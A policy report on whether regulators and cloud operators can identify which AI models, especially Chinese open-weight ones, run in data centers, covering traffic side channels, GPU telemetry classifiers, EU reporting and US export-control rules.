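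Token timing depends as much on the hardware as on the model. When the researchers ran the open models on a CPU instead of a GPU, each token took about ten times as long. They suggest recalibrating the classifier whenever the hardware changes, which a regulator would find difficult without knowing which chips each host uses.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent 60 prompts 100 times each to ten open models with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Their classifier identified the model from packet patterns alone with 97.7% balanced accuracy, which gives each model equal weight, compared with 10% for random guessing. With 20 candidate models, accuracy was 92.2%.

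Most of the information was in how each answer arrived in bursts of packets. Total response volume alone gave only 23% accuracy, even for a single conversation. Monthly or yearly traffic totals for a building would contain far less information.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to detect from similar traffic whether a user was asking about the legality of money laundering. They tested 28 models with 100 versions of that question and more than 11,000 unrelated questions. For 17 models, their classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations found with the share of alarms that were correct. The classifiers scored 99.9% for DeepSeek-R1 on Microsoft's servers and 99.4% on DeepSeek's own, so moving the Chinese model to an American host made no practical difference to this leak.

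However, McDonald and Bar Or tested each combination of model and provider separately. An observer using their method would already know which model was answering, but a regulator would be trying to find that out. *Whisper Leak* is good evidence that encrypted traffic reveals information about conversations, but it does not show that the traffic identifies models.

The two identification studies are more relevant, but neither recorded traffic at a data center's shared connection. Pouryousef and colleagues assume that the observer can correctly separate each conversation from the rest. This may fail there when a host's software combines several users' requests into one connection, or when a marketplace such as OpenRouter passes on requests from many people. If a bank runs Qwen for its own staff inside the same building, the conversations may never reach the shared connection.

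The observer also needs a complete list of candidate models, with example recordings of each. The classifier always picks a model from its list, so it would mislabel any model that isn't on it. Derivatives make this a serious problem because their traffic can differ from their parent model's. In the test, the classifier correctly labeled 100% of the conversations with Qwen3-14B and 96.7% of those with MegaScience, a derivative of it specialized in science. A regulator looking for Chinese origin might therefore need recordings of a large share of the 100,000 or more Qwen derivatives.

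Ordinary changes in use also lower the accuracy. In a separate test by Pouryousef and colleagues, rewording the prompts cut accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing the setting for how random the answers are cut it to as little as 75%. After McDonald and Bar Or warned them, OpenAI and Microsoft also changed their traffic, adding random amounts of padding to streamed answers to protect users' privacy.

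Traffic analysis could still provide a lead if a regulator already suspected one host and had recordings from the same service running known models. To make good recordings, the regulator would need either a copy of the host's set-up or an account with the service. With an account, the regulator could read the model's answers, which contain much more information than the traffic patterns.

### What governments collect

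Governments mostly collect information about data centers to plan power grids and reduce energy use. The EU has one of the more detailed systems. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* applies to data centers whose installed computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kW. Their operators must report figures for the previous calendar year to a European database by May 15 each year.

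The EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, an industry association's guide to the rules, lists 31 reporting items, none of which covers which AI model the servers run, who developed it, or whether the servers do AI work. Seven items describe the site and its operation, including its name, location and type. Another 18 cover energy and sustainability, two cover server and storage capacity, and four cover data traffic. The required data include floor area, installed power and total energy consumption. Data Center Dynamics' *Emissions reporting scheme for European data centers approved* also mentions temperature settings, water use and reuse of waste heat.

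The form names the data center's owner and operator, but not the customers who rent space or servers there. A colocation operator may need energy figures from its customers to complete the report, and the regulation lets it collect them through an anonymous internal system. The domestic host could therefore supply its figures without being named even in the data the operator collects.

The Commission can see every site's report, and each member state can see those from its own territory. Both must keep the individual reports confidential, and the public sees only national and EU totals. A draft scheme from the European Commission (2026) would give each data center a public label showing its name, type, operator, location and a grade for water use. The label would make sites easier to compare, but it wouldn't describe their software either.

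Many sites that could run a large open-weight model are also too small to have to report. Vercellino and colleagues cite a maximum rating of 10.2 kW for an eight-GPU H100 server. A company could install 49 of these servers in its own building and stay just under the 500 kW reporting threshold. One server, at about 2% of the threshold, could serve a model the size of Hy4 if its chips had enough memory.

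In the United States, utilities have meter readings for billing, and grid organizations investigate large disturbances. Vercellino and colleagues describe one in Virginia in 2024, when 1.5 gigawatts of data center load dropped off the grid within 82 seconds after a power line fault. They also report that the largest cloud companies rarely disclose the power use of individual sites because the companies consider it commercially sensitive. A regulator with the legal power to demand those figures would learn much about the size of American data centers, but would have to ask someone with access to the machines or the service which models are running there.

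## What the cloud operator can see under each kind of service

A cloud operator that installs a model for its customers knows which model it is. A company that only rents out space or machines usually doesn't know, and has often promised not to look. For services between these two, the operator can learn more when it runs more of the software itself.

### From rented space to hosted models

| Service | What the provider runs | What it normally knows | What it could also inspect |
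|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation | Building, power, cooling | Tenant, floor space, electricity use | Power to each rack |
| Bare-metal rental | Also the server hardware and network | Customer, server type, hours rented, amount of traffic | Where traffic comes from and goes to |
| Virtual machine | Also the software that divides up the server | Also the size of each virtual machine and its disk | Contents of memory and disks |
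| Managed cluster | Also the operating system and job scheduler | Also each job's size, duration and GPU readings | Start commands, logs, files |
| Managed model service | Also the model and serving software | Also the model's name and each customer's token count | Prompts and answers |

In colocation, the landlord has no account on the customer's servers. If the domestic host put its own server in a rented cage, only the host would have records of the software, so a regulator would have to ask the host directly.

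In a bare-metal service, the operator rents out a whole server. Heim and colleagues explain that the customer is responsible for all the software, while the operator still controls the network. The operator could therefore notice a customer downloading a large model, as an internet provider could. Detailed GPU readings usually come from a driver that the customer installs, so the operator generally needs the customer's cooperation to collect them.

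A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer but runs on a server that the operator controls through a program called a hypervisor. The operator could in principle use the hypervisor to copy the virtual machine's memory and search it for model weights. Confidential computing, which encrypts the memory while the machine runs, is meant to prevent this.

In a managed cluster, the operator maintains the operating system, the GPU drivers and a scheduler that assigns jobs to servers. The operator can read the GPU sensors without asking the customer, and the scheduler may store the command that started each job. That command often includes the model's name, so a search of those records might find "DeepSeek-V3". A match would only be a lead, since companies often give their models internal names.

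In a managed model service, the operator needs the model's name to load the weights and bill for tokens. Microsoft, for example, has served DeepSeek-R1 from its own servers. Such an operator could use its billing records to calculate how many tokens from Chinese-origin models each customer bought. It would still have to find out the origin of every model in its catalog, including derivatives sold under American brands.

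The three example customers each rent a bare-metal server or a virtual machine from an IaaS operator. The operator has the same kinds of records about all three, and those records don't normally show which model a customer runs. If the domestic host used the operator's managed copy of Hy4 instead of installing its own, the operator would know immediately that the host was using Hy4. The domestic developer's model is private, so the developer could switch to a managed service only if the service accepted uploaded weights.

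The operator's ignorance of which model is running matters less when the customer sells public access to it. A host that offers Hy4 has to tell buyers which model they are paying for, so a regulator could find the name on its price list. Regulators are more likely to miss private deployments. A bank that rents the same server and runs Qwen only for its own staff has no reason to publish the model's name, and the operator has no routine record of it.

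### What operators promise not to do

Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor their users' workloads, partly to protect privacy, although Tan notes that they technically could. According to Heim and colleagues, providers access customers' data without permission only when they must to keep the cluster working or to comply with the law. Providers typically have internal rules about which employees may open the data, and they audit that access.

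Providers give themselves much more freedom with information about how customers use the service. Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave, and found that they collect names, payment details, IP addresses and records of use. They also share some of this information with other companies to prevent fraud or market their services, and with governments that make an enforceable request.

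A regulator with the right legal powers could therefore get a list of everyone who rents an eight-GPU server without asking the operator to break its usual promises. Finding out which model each server runs would be much more intrusive, because the operator would have to open customers' files. The operator wouldn't know in advance which customers had Chinese models, so it couldn't limit the search to them. To find the domestic host, it might also have to open the domestic developer's unpublished weights, which could be that company's most valuable trade secret.

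The managed model service largely avoids this conflict. The operator installed the model, so the model's name is in the operator's own business records, and the operator can report it without reading anyone's prompts.

Legal exceptions to these promises don't apply equally to all customers. Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect intelligence about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. That power might cover the Chinese-owned customer's engineers in Shanghai, but it would be poorly suited to the domestic host, which is an American company with American owners.

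### *Governing Through the Cloud*

In 2024, Heim and colleagues published the standard account of what cloud companies could do for AI regulators. They argued that providers could act as intermediaries between governments and AI companies, much as banks help enforce money-laundering laws. They interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and examined published policies and technical research. They focused mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and on the very large clusters that companies use to build and run them.

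The paper gives providers four roles:

- **Securer:** protect buildings, networks and customers' model weights against theft and attack.
- **Record keeper:** store information about who the customers are and how much computing they use.
- **Verifier:** check customers' identities and what they say about their work.
- **Enforcer:** limit or cut off computing for customers who break the rules.

Record keeping was already routine in 2024 because providers need records to send bills and maintain their machines. Closing a customer's account was also easy. Heim and colleagues judged that a provider could not block a particular model without looking at customers' code or data. A provider could therefore close the domestic host's account if someone else reported which model the host ran, but it couldn't reliably find such customers itself.

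Strong security can make verification harder. The measures that stop thieves from copying a customer's weights may also keep the provider's own staff from seeing them, and customers pay for that protection.

The paper divides the information a provider might use into five categories. The last column below applies them to the three example customers.

| Category | Examples | Did providers collect it in 2024? | Who would stand out? |
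|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, payment card, IP addresses | Yes | The Chinese-owned customer, if the provider can trace its owners |
| Billing records | Type of server, hours of use | Yes | Nobody |
| Cluster readings | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Nobody |
| Server readings | How busy the GPU's cores and memory are | Some did | Nobody reliably |
| Code and data | Programs, weights, settings | No | The domestic host, if the provider recognizes the weights |

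Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could probably use the first four categories to verify who the customer is, what type of work it is doing, and how much computing it has used. Providers would need the fifth category to verify details such as which model a customer has deployed. The researchers suggested that confidential computing might eventually let customers prove such details without revealing the rest of their code and data.

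The amount of computing is the easiest to estimate from billing records:

operations ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds × share of capacity in use

The example server's eight GPUs can together perform 30 quadrillion operations per second, or about 7.8 × 10²² operations over 30 days at full capacity. This figure is the same for all three customers, and it is an upper limit because no server runs at its peak all the time.

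It is also tiny by the standards of the rules Heim and colleagues had in mind. A 2023 US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The example server would need more than a century to perform that many. Heim and colleagues recommend starting with the largest customers and ignoring the vast majority of workloads, which makes sense for finding frontier training. A provider that followed this advice would exclude all three example customers without checking what they run, even though one server can run a very large open-weight model.

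### Telling kinds of work apart

The paper's claim that the type of work can be identified rests partly on experiments in workload classification, which uses measurements to infer what kind of task a computer is running. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released recordings from 3,430 labeled jobs on a research cluster at MIT. The jobs trained neural networks from ten families, divided into 26 variants. Each recording included seven GPU readings, such as power, temperature and memory in use.

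The task was to name the variant from about a minute of readings. Tang and colleagues' best accuracy in one group of tests was 93%, using the middle minute of each job. Accuracy was often lower for the first minute, possibly because different networks load their data similarly. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning* (2022), Weiss, McDonald and colleagues summarized the whole recording instead and achieved more than 95% accuracy, the figure Heim and colleagues cite.

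Naming a network from its sensor readings seems close to what a regulator of foreign models would want, but this test covered only training jobs for older networks that process images, text or graphs. None of the jobs involved a large language model answering users. The 95% figure may also be too high. Weiss and colleagues had 19,481 GPU recordings from 3,430 jobs because many jobs used several GPUs. They split the recordings randomly, keeping the mix of network types equal, but describe no step to keep recordings from the same job together. The classifier may therefore have been trained on a recording from one GPU and tested on a nearly identical recording from another GPU in the same job.

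Heim and colleagues questioned whether such results would carry over to commercial clouds. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use, and had tested few types and sizes of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake could lead a provider to report an innocent customer. Customers can also disguise their workloads, and some classifiers then miss more than half of the cases they should catch.

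Newer experiments have dealt with some of these problems. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Once a second, they read nine standard measurements that any recent Nvidia GPU can report without slowing down. Their classifier separated training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy. On GPU types missing from its training data, its accuracy on undisguised work was at least 99.4%.

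The researchers' inference runs included Alibaba's Qwen2.5, France's Mistral models, and DeepSeek-V3 and R1. They labeled every run "inference" because they wanted to detect hidden training. To keep the classifier from learning patterns specific to particular models, they removed absolute levels of memory, power and clock speed from the step that separates training from inference. Memory use is one of the readings most likely to help an operator tell Hy4 from Mistral Large 4, so a classifier can get better at recognizing inference without getting better at identifying the model.

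Rahman and Tajdari also tested whether a simple rule based on operations per byte could identify training, but 101 of 286 non-training set-ups fell within the range for training. They therefore had to track how the readings changed over time. Their tests used at most eight GPUs and didn't include a server answering many users at once, which is what the domestic host runs.

Other researchers have measured the GPU from outside, because software readings are only as trustworthy as the company that controls the software. This matters most when a company runs its own servers and has something to hide. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports the power-cable experiment mentioned earlier, which used one Nvidia H200, 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The 97% accuracy was measured on models that were not in the classifier's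 training data. This is a good result for detecting training, and it again depends on features that different models share. An auditor would also need physical access to each monitored server.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a way to check whether a customer is doing the work it declared. The monitor records a GPU's electric current during permitted work and flags any later departure from that pattern. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

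This method might suit a rule that requires customers to declare their models. An operator could record the domestic developer's server while it runs the declared model, then watch for a change. Kimpson's experiment doesn't show whether this would work, because all of his AI tasks used a single 168-million-parameter design and the monitor was meant to detect training. The recordings also have to cover all normal activity. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle GPU, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time. The operator would probably need new recordings whenever the developer changed its number format, batch size or serving software.

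### Why an accurate classifier still raises false alarms

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 workloads, 5% of which are the kind a regulator wants to find, and a classifier correctly labels 95% of these targets and 95% of the other workloads. It flags 475 of the 500 targets and misses 25. It also wrongly flags 475 of the other 9,500 workloads, so half of its 950 flags are wrong.

In general:

share of flags that are correct = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

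Here p is the share of workloads that are targets, d is the share of targets that the classifier detects, and f is the share of other workloads that it wrongly flags. The result depends heavily on p.

| Classifier | Targets among 10,000 workloads | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% right on both groups | 100 | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 95% right on both groups | 500 | 475 | 475 | 50% |
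| 95% right on both groups | 3,000 | 2,850 | 350 | 11% |
| Rahman and Tajdari's rates | 100 | 99 | 303 | 75% |
| Rahman and Tajdari's rates | 500 | 495 | 291 | 37% |

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. In their own data, 97% of its flags were correct, mainly because 62% of the runs were training. On a cloud where only 5% of workloads were training, more than a third of its flags would be wrong at the same error rates.

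Running the classifier again may not help, because a workload that looks like training once will probably look like training again. The operator therefore needs other evidence. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare their work in advance, comparing the declaration with the classifier's result, and investigating when the two disagree or the result is uncertain. In the first example, an operator that investigated every flag would question 475 customers who had done nothing unusual.

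Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when an operator monitors thousands of GPUs continuously. If Kimpson's rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours held for each of 10,000 GPUs, the operator would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A single alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate, but the true rate would have to be thousands of times lower before a small team could check every alarm.

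Chinese models may be common enough on some clouds to make false alarms a smaller problem. If 30% of workloads ran them, about one in nine flags from a 95% accurate classifier would be wrong. However, none of these studies built or tested a classifier for model origin, so nobody knows whether an operator could approach that accuracy.

### Can hardware readings identify the model?

Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider needs code or data to verify the specific model. That was reasonable in 2024 but now looks slightly too strong. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites security studies that used GPU measurements to identify the language model, or model family, another customer was running. In *PAGE404* (2026), a classifier trained on recordings from one host picked the right model out of 20 with 72% accuracy at another host, compared with about 5% for random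 guessing.

An operator with a short list of candidate models might therefore get a useful clue without opening any files. The task would be much harder with thousands of possible models, and an error rate of 28% would produce many false alarms. The measurements may also become harder to get, because Nvidia responded to one of the studies by recommending that telemetry be turned off in some deployments, including those that use confidential computing.

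*PAGE404* attributes the result to the models' structure. A derivative of Qwen usually has the same structure as Qwen, so a classifier might label it as Qwen and help a regulator identify its origin. But an American model that only borrows Qwen's architecture could get the same label, which would mislead the regulator.

A more modest approach is to check the model's size. sept-usc's *Wave*, the code for a 2026 conference paper, uses detailed GPU counters to test whether a model is at least or at most as large as claimed. The tests use claims 25% below or above the true size. According to Rahman and Tajdari, collecting these counters adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-minute job would take between 13 and 54 minutes. That makes the method practical only for occasional spot checks. If it works on models as large as Hy4, a check could expose a customer who declared a 7-billion-parameter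 model but was running Hy4. It couldn't show where the model came from.

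## What existing customer and chip rules require

Cloud operators know who rents their chips and how many, but they usually open customers' files only when the law requires it. Current and proposed American rules on chips and cloud customers cover owners, locations and amounts of computing. None of them requires the name of an open-weight model that a customer downloads and runs. Some rules on government purchases and on model developers name models, but they apply to few of the data centers that run them.

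The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes most of the American rules. It measures a chip's computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers.

| Rule | Who reports | About whom | Threshold | Is the model named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
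| Remote access rule, in force since November 2026 | Whoever ships the chips or changes their use abroad | Customers headquartered in China and certain other countries | More than 12 million TPP | No |
| Chip rule, in force since January 2026 | Exporters of mid-range AI chips to China | The buyer and its remote users | Every application | No |
| KYC proposal, January 2024 | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Foreign customers | None for identity checks | No |
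| Cluster proposal, September 2024 | US companies | Themselves | 10²⁶ operations, or a very large cluster | Only models the company trains |
| Procurement bans | Government suppliers and agencies | Their own software | None | Usually the developer |
| EU AI Act | Model developers | Their own models | Extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Yes, but not where it runs |

### Renting a chip without exporting it

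An American company that ships a controlled chip to Shanghai is exporting it and needs a license. If an engineer in Shanghai instead logs in to a chip in Singapore, the chip doesn't cross a border. BIS accepted this distinction in a January 2009 advisory opinion, which concluded that selling computing power through the cloud was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, the main US export rules, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The agency reaffirmed that position in 2014.

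BIS similarly held that a company could let foreigners use software on its American server without exporting anything, provided they couldn't download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology. By the same logic, a company exports nothing when a person in Shanghai sends prompts to its model in Texas and receives only answers.

These opinions left a gap once the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to restrict chips by the buyer's nationality. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a license to receive advanced chips, even at a subsidiary in another country. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that this requirement still applied. A Chinese company therefore needed a license to put its own chips in a Singapore building, but according to Wiley Rein's description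 of the law before November 2026, it could rent the same chips from a Singaporean company without one.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of that gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. BIS published the rule on November 19, and it took effect the same day. Following an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is the same kind of chip that earlier rules called an AI chip.

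The rule doesn't treat logging in to a chip as an export. It restricts the shipment of the chip according to who will use it later. Under the new section, § 744.24, a company needs a license if all of these conditions hold:

1. It exports a covered chip from the United States, moves it between foreign countries, or transfers it within a foreign country.
2. It has "knowledge" that the chip will go to a data center serving companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. D:5 is the list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.
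3. The data center will provide those companies with more than 12 million TPP.
4. The chips will not be used for an exempt purpose, the "commercial recommender systems" discussed below.

BIS reviews applications case by case. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a US chip remains covered after a foreign company builds it into a server. Unlike many other export rules, this rule doesn't ignore small amounts of American content in foreign products.

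Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. A chip seller therefore can't protect itself by refusing to ask who will rent the chips. BIS expects data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to check their customers thoroughly, including for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Neither the knowledge standard nor these checks require companies to ask which model a customer will run.

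The license requirement can also apply after delivery. Suppose a data center in Japan buys chips to serve Japanese banks and later rents most of them to a Chinese company. If the Chinese company's share passes the threshold, the change of use counts as a transfer and the operator needs a license. Operators therefore have to track who owns their customers and how much computing those customers have rented. Data centers that already provided more than the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

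Morrison Foerster notes that BIS makes significant but "contestable" assertions about earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. An operator who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have good reason to dispute any suggestion that the service was already illegal.

### What 12 million TPP means in chips

Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The number of H100s at the threshold is:

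12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 759.5

It therefore takes 760 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each, to exceed the limit. Each server has about 126,400 TPP, or 1% of the limit.

One server is enough to run a very large model. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory, and a server with eight H200s has about 1,100 GB. Tencent's Hy4 takes up 770 GB at 8 bits per weight, so a Chinese company could run it on one such server in Japan and use only 1% of the limit.

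It takes fewer fast chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia's B200 has about 36,000 TPP, so 334 of them exceed it. The example server in the earlier Hy4 calculations performs 30 quadrillion operations per second. If those operations use 8-bit numbers, each server has 240,000 TPP, and 50 servers have exactly 12 million. A license is needed only above that figure, so a Chinese company could rent all 50 abroad without one and serve Hy4 to about 12,800 users at once.

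The threshold makes more sense for the cases that worried BIS. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech reportedly used about 2,300 chips in Indonesia. Even if each chip were only as powerful as an H100, they would total about 36 million TPP, three times the limit.

A company can't avoid the limit just by spreading its chips over several buildings. BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

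It is less clear how the limit applies when one site serves several Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster describe the total as computing provided to "companies", while Wiley Rein refer to computing provided to "an entity". Two unrelated Chinese customers with 7 million TPP each would together exceed the limit on Morrison Foerster's reading, but neither would exceed it on Wiley Rein's. TPP also measures capacity and has no unit of time, so the figure alone doesn't determine how to count a chip that a Chinese customer rents for one hour a day. Morrison Foerster recommend that companies comment on the threshold and the aggregation method before the comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

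### The headquarters test

The rule depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, while a model's origin depends on where its developer is headquartered, so the two tests often produce different results.

A French-owned company could install 10,000 H100s near Paris, run Kimi on all of them, and sell the answers to French customers without needing a license under § 744.24. It would be running a Chinese model on 13 times the threshold amount of computing, but it wouldn't be supplying that computing to a Chinese company. A Chinese company that rented 800 H100s in the same building to run OpenAI's gpt-oss would exceed the threshold, even though the model is American.

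The rule covers indirect access and computing provided "for" a Chinese company. This should stop a Chinese company from using a reseller in Dubai to conceal its access, if someone discovers the connection. DeepSeek does not become the customer when someone else runs its weights, because it receives no computing power.

BIS separately requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on illegally. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reported that Singapore's government was consulting affected companies. BIS would learn a data center's location and intended users from a license application, even when none of the users is Chinese, but the application concerns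 where the chips are going, not which model they will run.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The fourth condition is the only one that depends on what the chips run. BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media company shows. The agency reasons that these systems don't pose the same national security threat as training or running advanced AI models.

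If a Chinese video company rents 2,000 H100s in Frankfurt and uses them all to run its recommender, it should not need a license. If it moves 1,000 of them to a chatbot, those chips alone exceed the threshold. The customer, chips and bill would be the same in both cases, so the operator's ordinary records wouldn't reveal the change.

An operator could ask the customer to declare its workload, then check the declaration against hardware readings. But classifiers built to detect training may be less accurate at telling recommendation systems from chatbots.

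The exemption's boundary may also be hard to draw. An online shop might use Qwen to turn product descriptions into numbers for its recommender, and the same servers could use Qwen to answer customers' questions. The model's name would be the same for both uses, so an inspector would have to find out what the model was doing. The exemption requires some knowledge of the workload, but it gives the operator no reason to record whether the model is Qwen, gpt-oss or the customer's own.

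### Data centers inside the United States

BIS calls the affected sites "overseas data centers" in its summary, but a later passage covers data centers "wherever located". On its own, the later phrase could include data centers in the United States.

The chip license requirement applies only to exports (shipments out of the United States), reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (changes of user or use within one foreign country). An American data center that buys chips from an American seller and keeps them does none of these things. Neither does a manufacturer that ships chips from Taiwan to Texas, because the United States is not a foreign country under the rules. "Wherever located" therefore means in any foreign country, including close allies.

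The agency's other documents support this reading. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it aims to control the use of US technology "located in foreign data centers". Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers to data centers in "third countries". BIS's May guidance applied the existing headquarters rule to "all destinations outside the United States". Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but a customer that rents a chip to run a model doesn't normally receive either.

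Chips in the United States might still count toward a foreign site's total. If an operator links a data center in Virginia with one in Ireland so that they work as a single system, BIS might count both when it calculates the computing power available to a Chinese customer. That could affect a later shipment to Ireland, but it wouldn't require a license for the chips already in Virginia.

The Chinese-owned customer in the American data center can therefore keep renting its server and could rent far more than 12 million TPP there without triggering § 744.24.

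### Chips sold to China

The January 2026 rule covers chips that physically go to China or Macau. It lets BIS consider applications case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, such as the H200 (Federal Register, 2026). BIS previously presumed it would deny such applications.

The American exporter must supply most of the information. It must describe the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, which are meant to keep out military and other prohibited users. It must also list any intended remote users of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) who are located or headquartered in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The exporter gets these names from the buyer or another party to the sale. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before shipment. Exports of a given chip may not exceed half the computing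 power that its maker has shipped to US customers.

BIS would learn from this list which companies plan to use a Chinese data center's chips remotely, but not whether those companies run Qwen, DeepSeek or an American open-weight model. The rule sets no minimum number of chips, so even a small shipment requires the list.

The rule mentions model weights in one place. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its IaaS users will transfer weights trained on them to anyone not named on the license, unless BIS agrees. Taken literally, this could stop a Chinese developer that rents the chips from publishing an open-weight model trained on them, since anyone could download it. BIS would learn something about such a model's training, but it wouldn't learn about the American servers that later ran the model.

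### Proposals to check cloud customers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring US cloud infrastructure (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. Providers would collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and would make their foreign resellers run similar checks. Commerce had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025.

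The identity checks had no computing threshold, so renting a single server would have triggered them. A provider would first have had to determine whether a customer and its owners were American. It would then have had to verify the Chinese-owned customer's identity, but not check the domestic host or the domestic developer any further.

The proposal required a separate report when a provider knew that a foreign customer might train a large AI model capable of assisting malicious cyber activity. Commerce would set the technical conditions later. The report would describe the customer and the training run, so a provider would not have to file one for a foreign customer that only downloaded Qwen and used it to answer questions.

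The proposal also defined IaaS as computing that lets customers run software of their choice. A managed model service that offers only a fixed list of models might therefore fall outside the definition. In that case, the proposal would not have covered the providers that know which models their customers use.

In September 2024, BIS proposed that US companies report their own large AI projects every quarter. A company would have to report plans to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It would also have to report any computing cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had very fast connections between its machines. A cluster would need more than 3,300 of the example servers to reach that speed.

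The training threshold was high even for a leading open-weight model. Researchers often estimate training operations as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have required US companies to report any new model they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and who held its weights. They would not have had to report a copy of DeepSeek-V3 on an ordinary server. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3% of the reporting threshold. The proposal was meant to carry out the 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been rescinded, and BIS had not made the rule final by the end of 2025.

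A more direct bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate foreign users' remote access to controlled items, including over the internet. Because the bill doesn't depend on a shipment, it could cover foreigners who use chips inside the United States. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. Wiley Rein described remote access as outside US export controls until the November rule, so the bill evidently hadn't changed that by then. Even if it became law, BIS would need to write rules. The bill also concerns who uses the chips, regardless of which model they run.

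### Weights leaving and weights arriving

The United States briefly had a rule on model weights. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced a control on "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models." It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A company needed a license to export these weights, move them between foreign countries or transfer them within a foreign country.

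BIS wanted to stop China and other rivals from obtaining the most capable American models, whose developers keep the weights secret. A license requirement could give officials a chance to block a transfer. It would have had little value for weights anyone could already download, so the control left out open-weight models.

An American company that downloads Qwen is bringing weights into the United States, and those weights are already public. For both reasons, the control would not have covered Qwen, regardless of how much computing Alibaba had used to train it. If the domestic developer had trained a large enough closed model and wanted to run it on a server in India, it might have needed a license. Regulators could therefore have used the rule to learn about exports of American models, but not about imports of Chinese ones.

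BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed it, including the export classification for weights. Regulators lost no existing information about Chinese models as a result.

### Government purchasing bans

Procurement bans deal more directly with which model runs. Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia restricted it the following month. The US defense policy law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Defense Department to keep its systems free of AI developed by DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. The law also restricts contractors' use of that AI on defense contracts.

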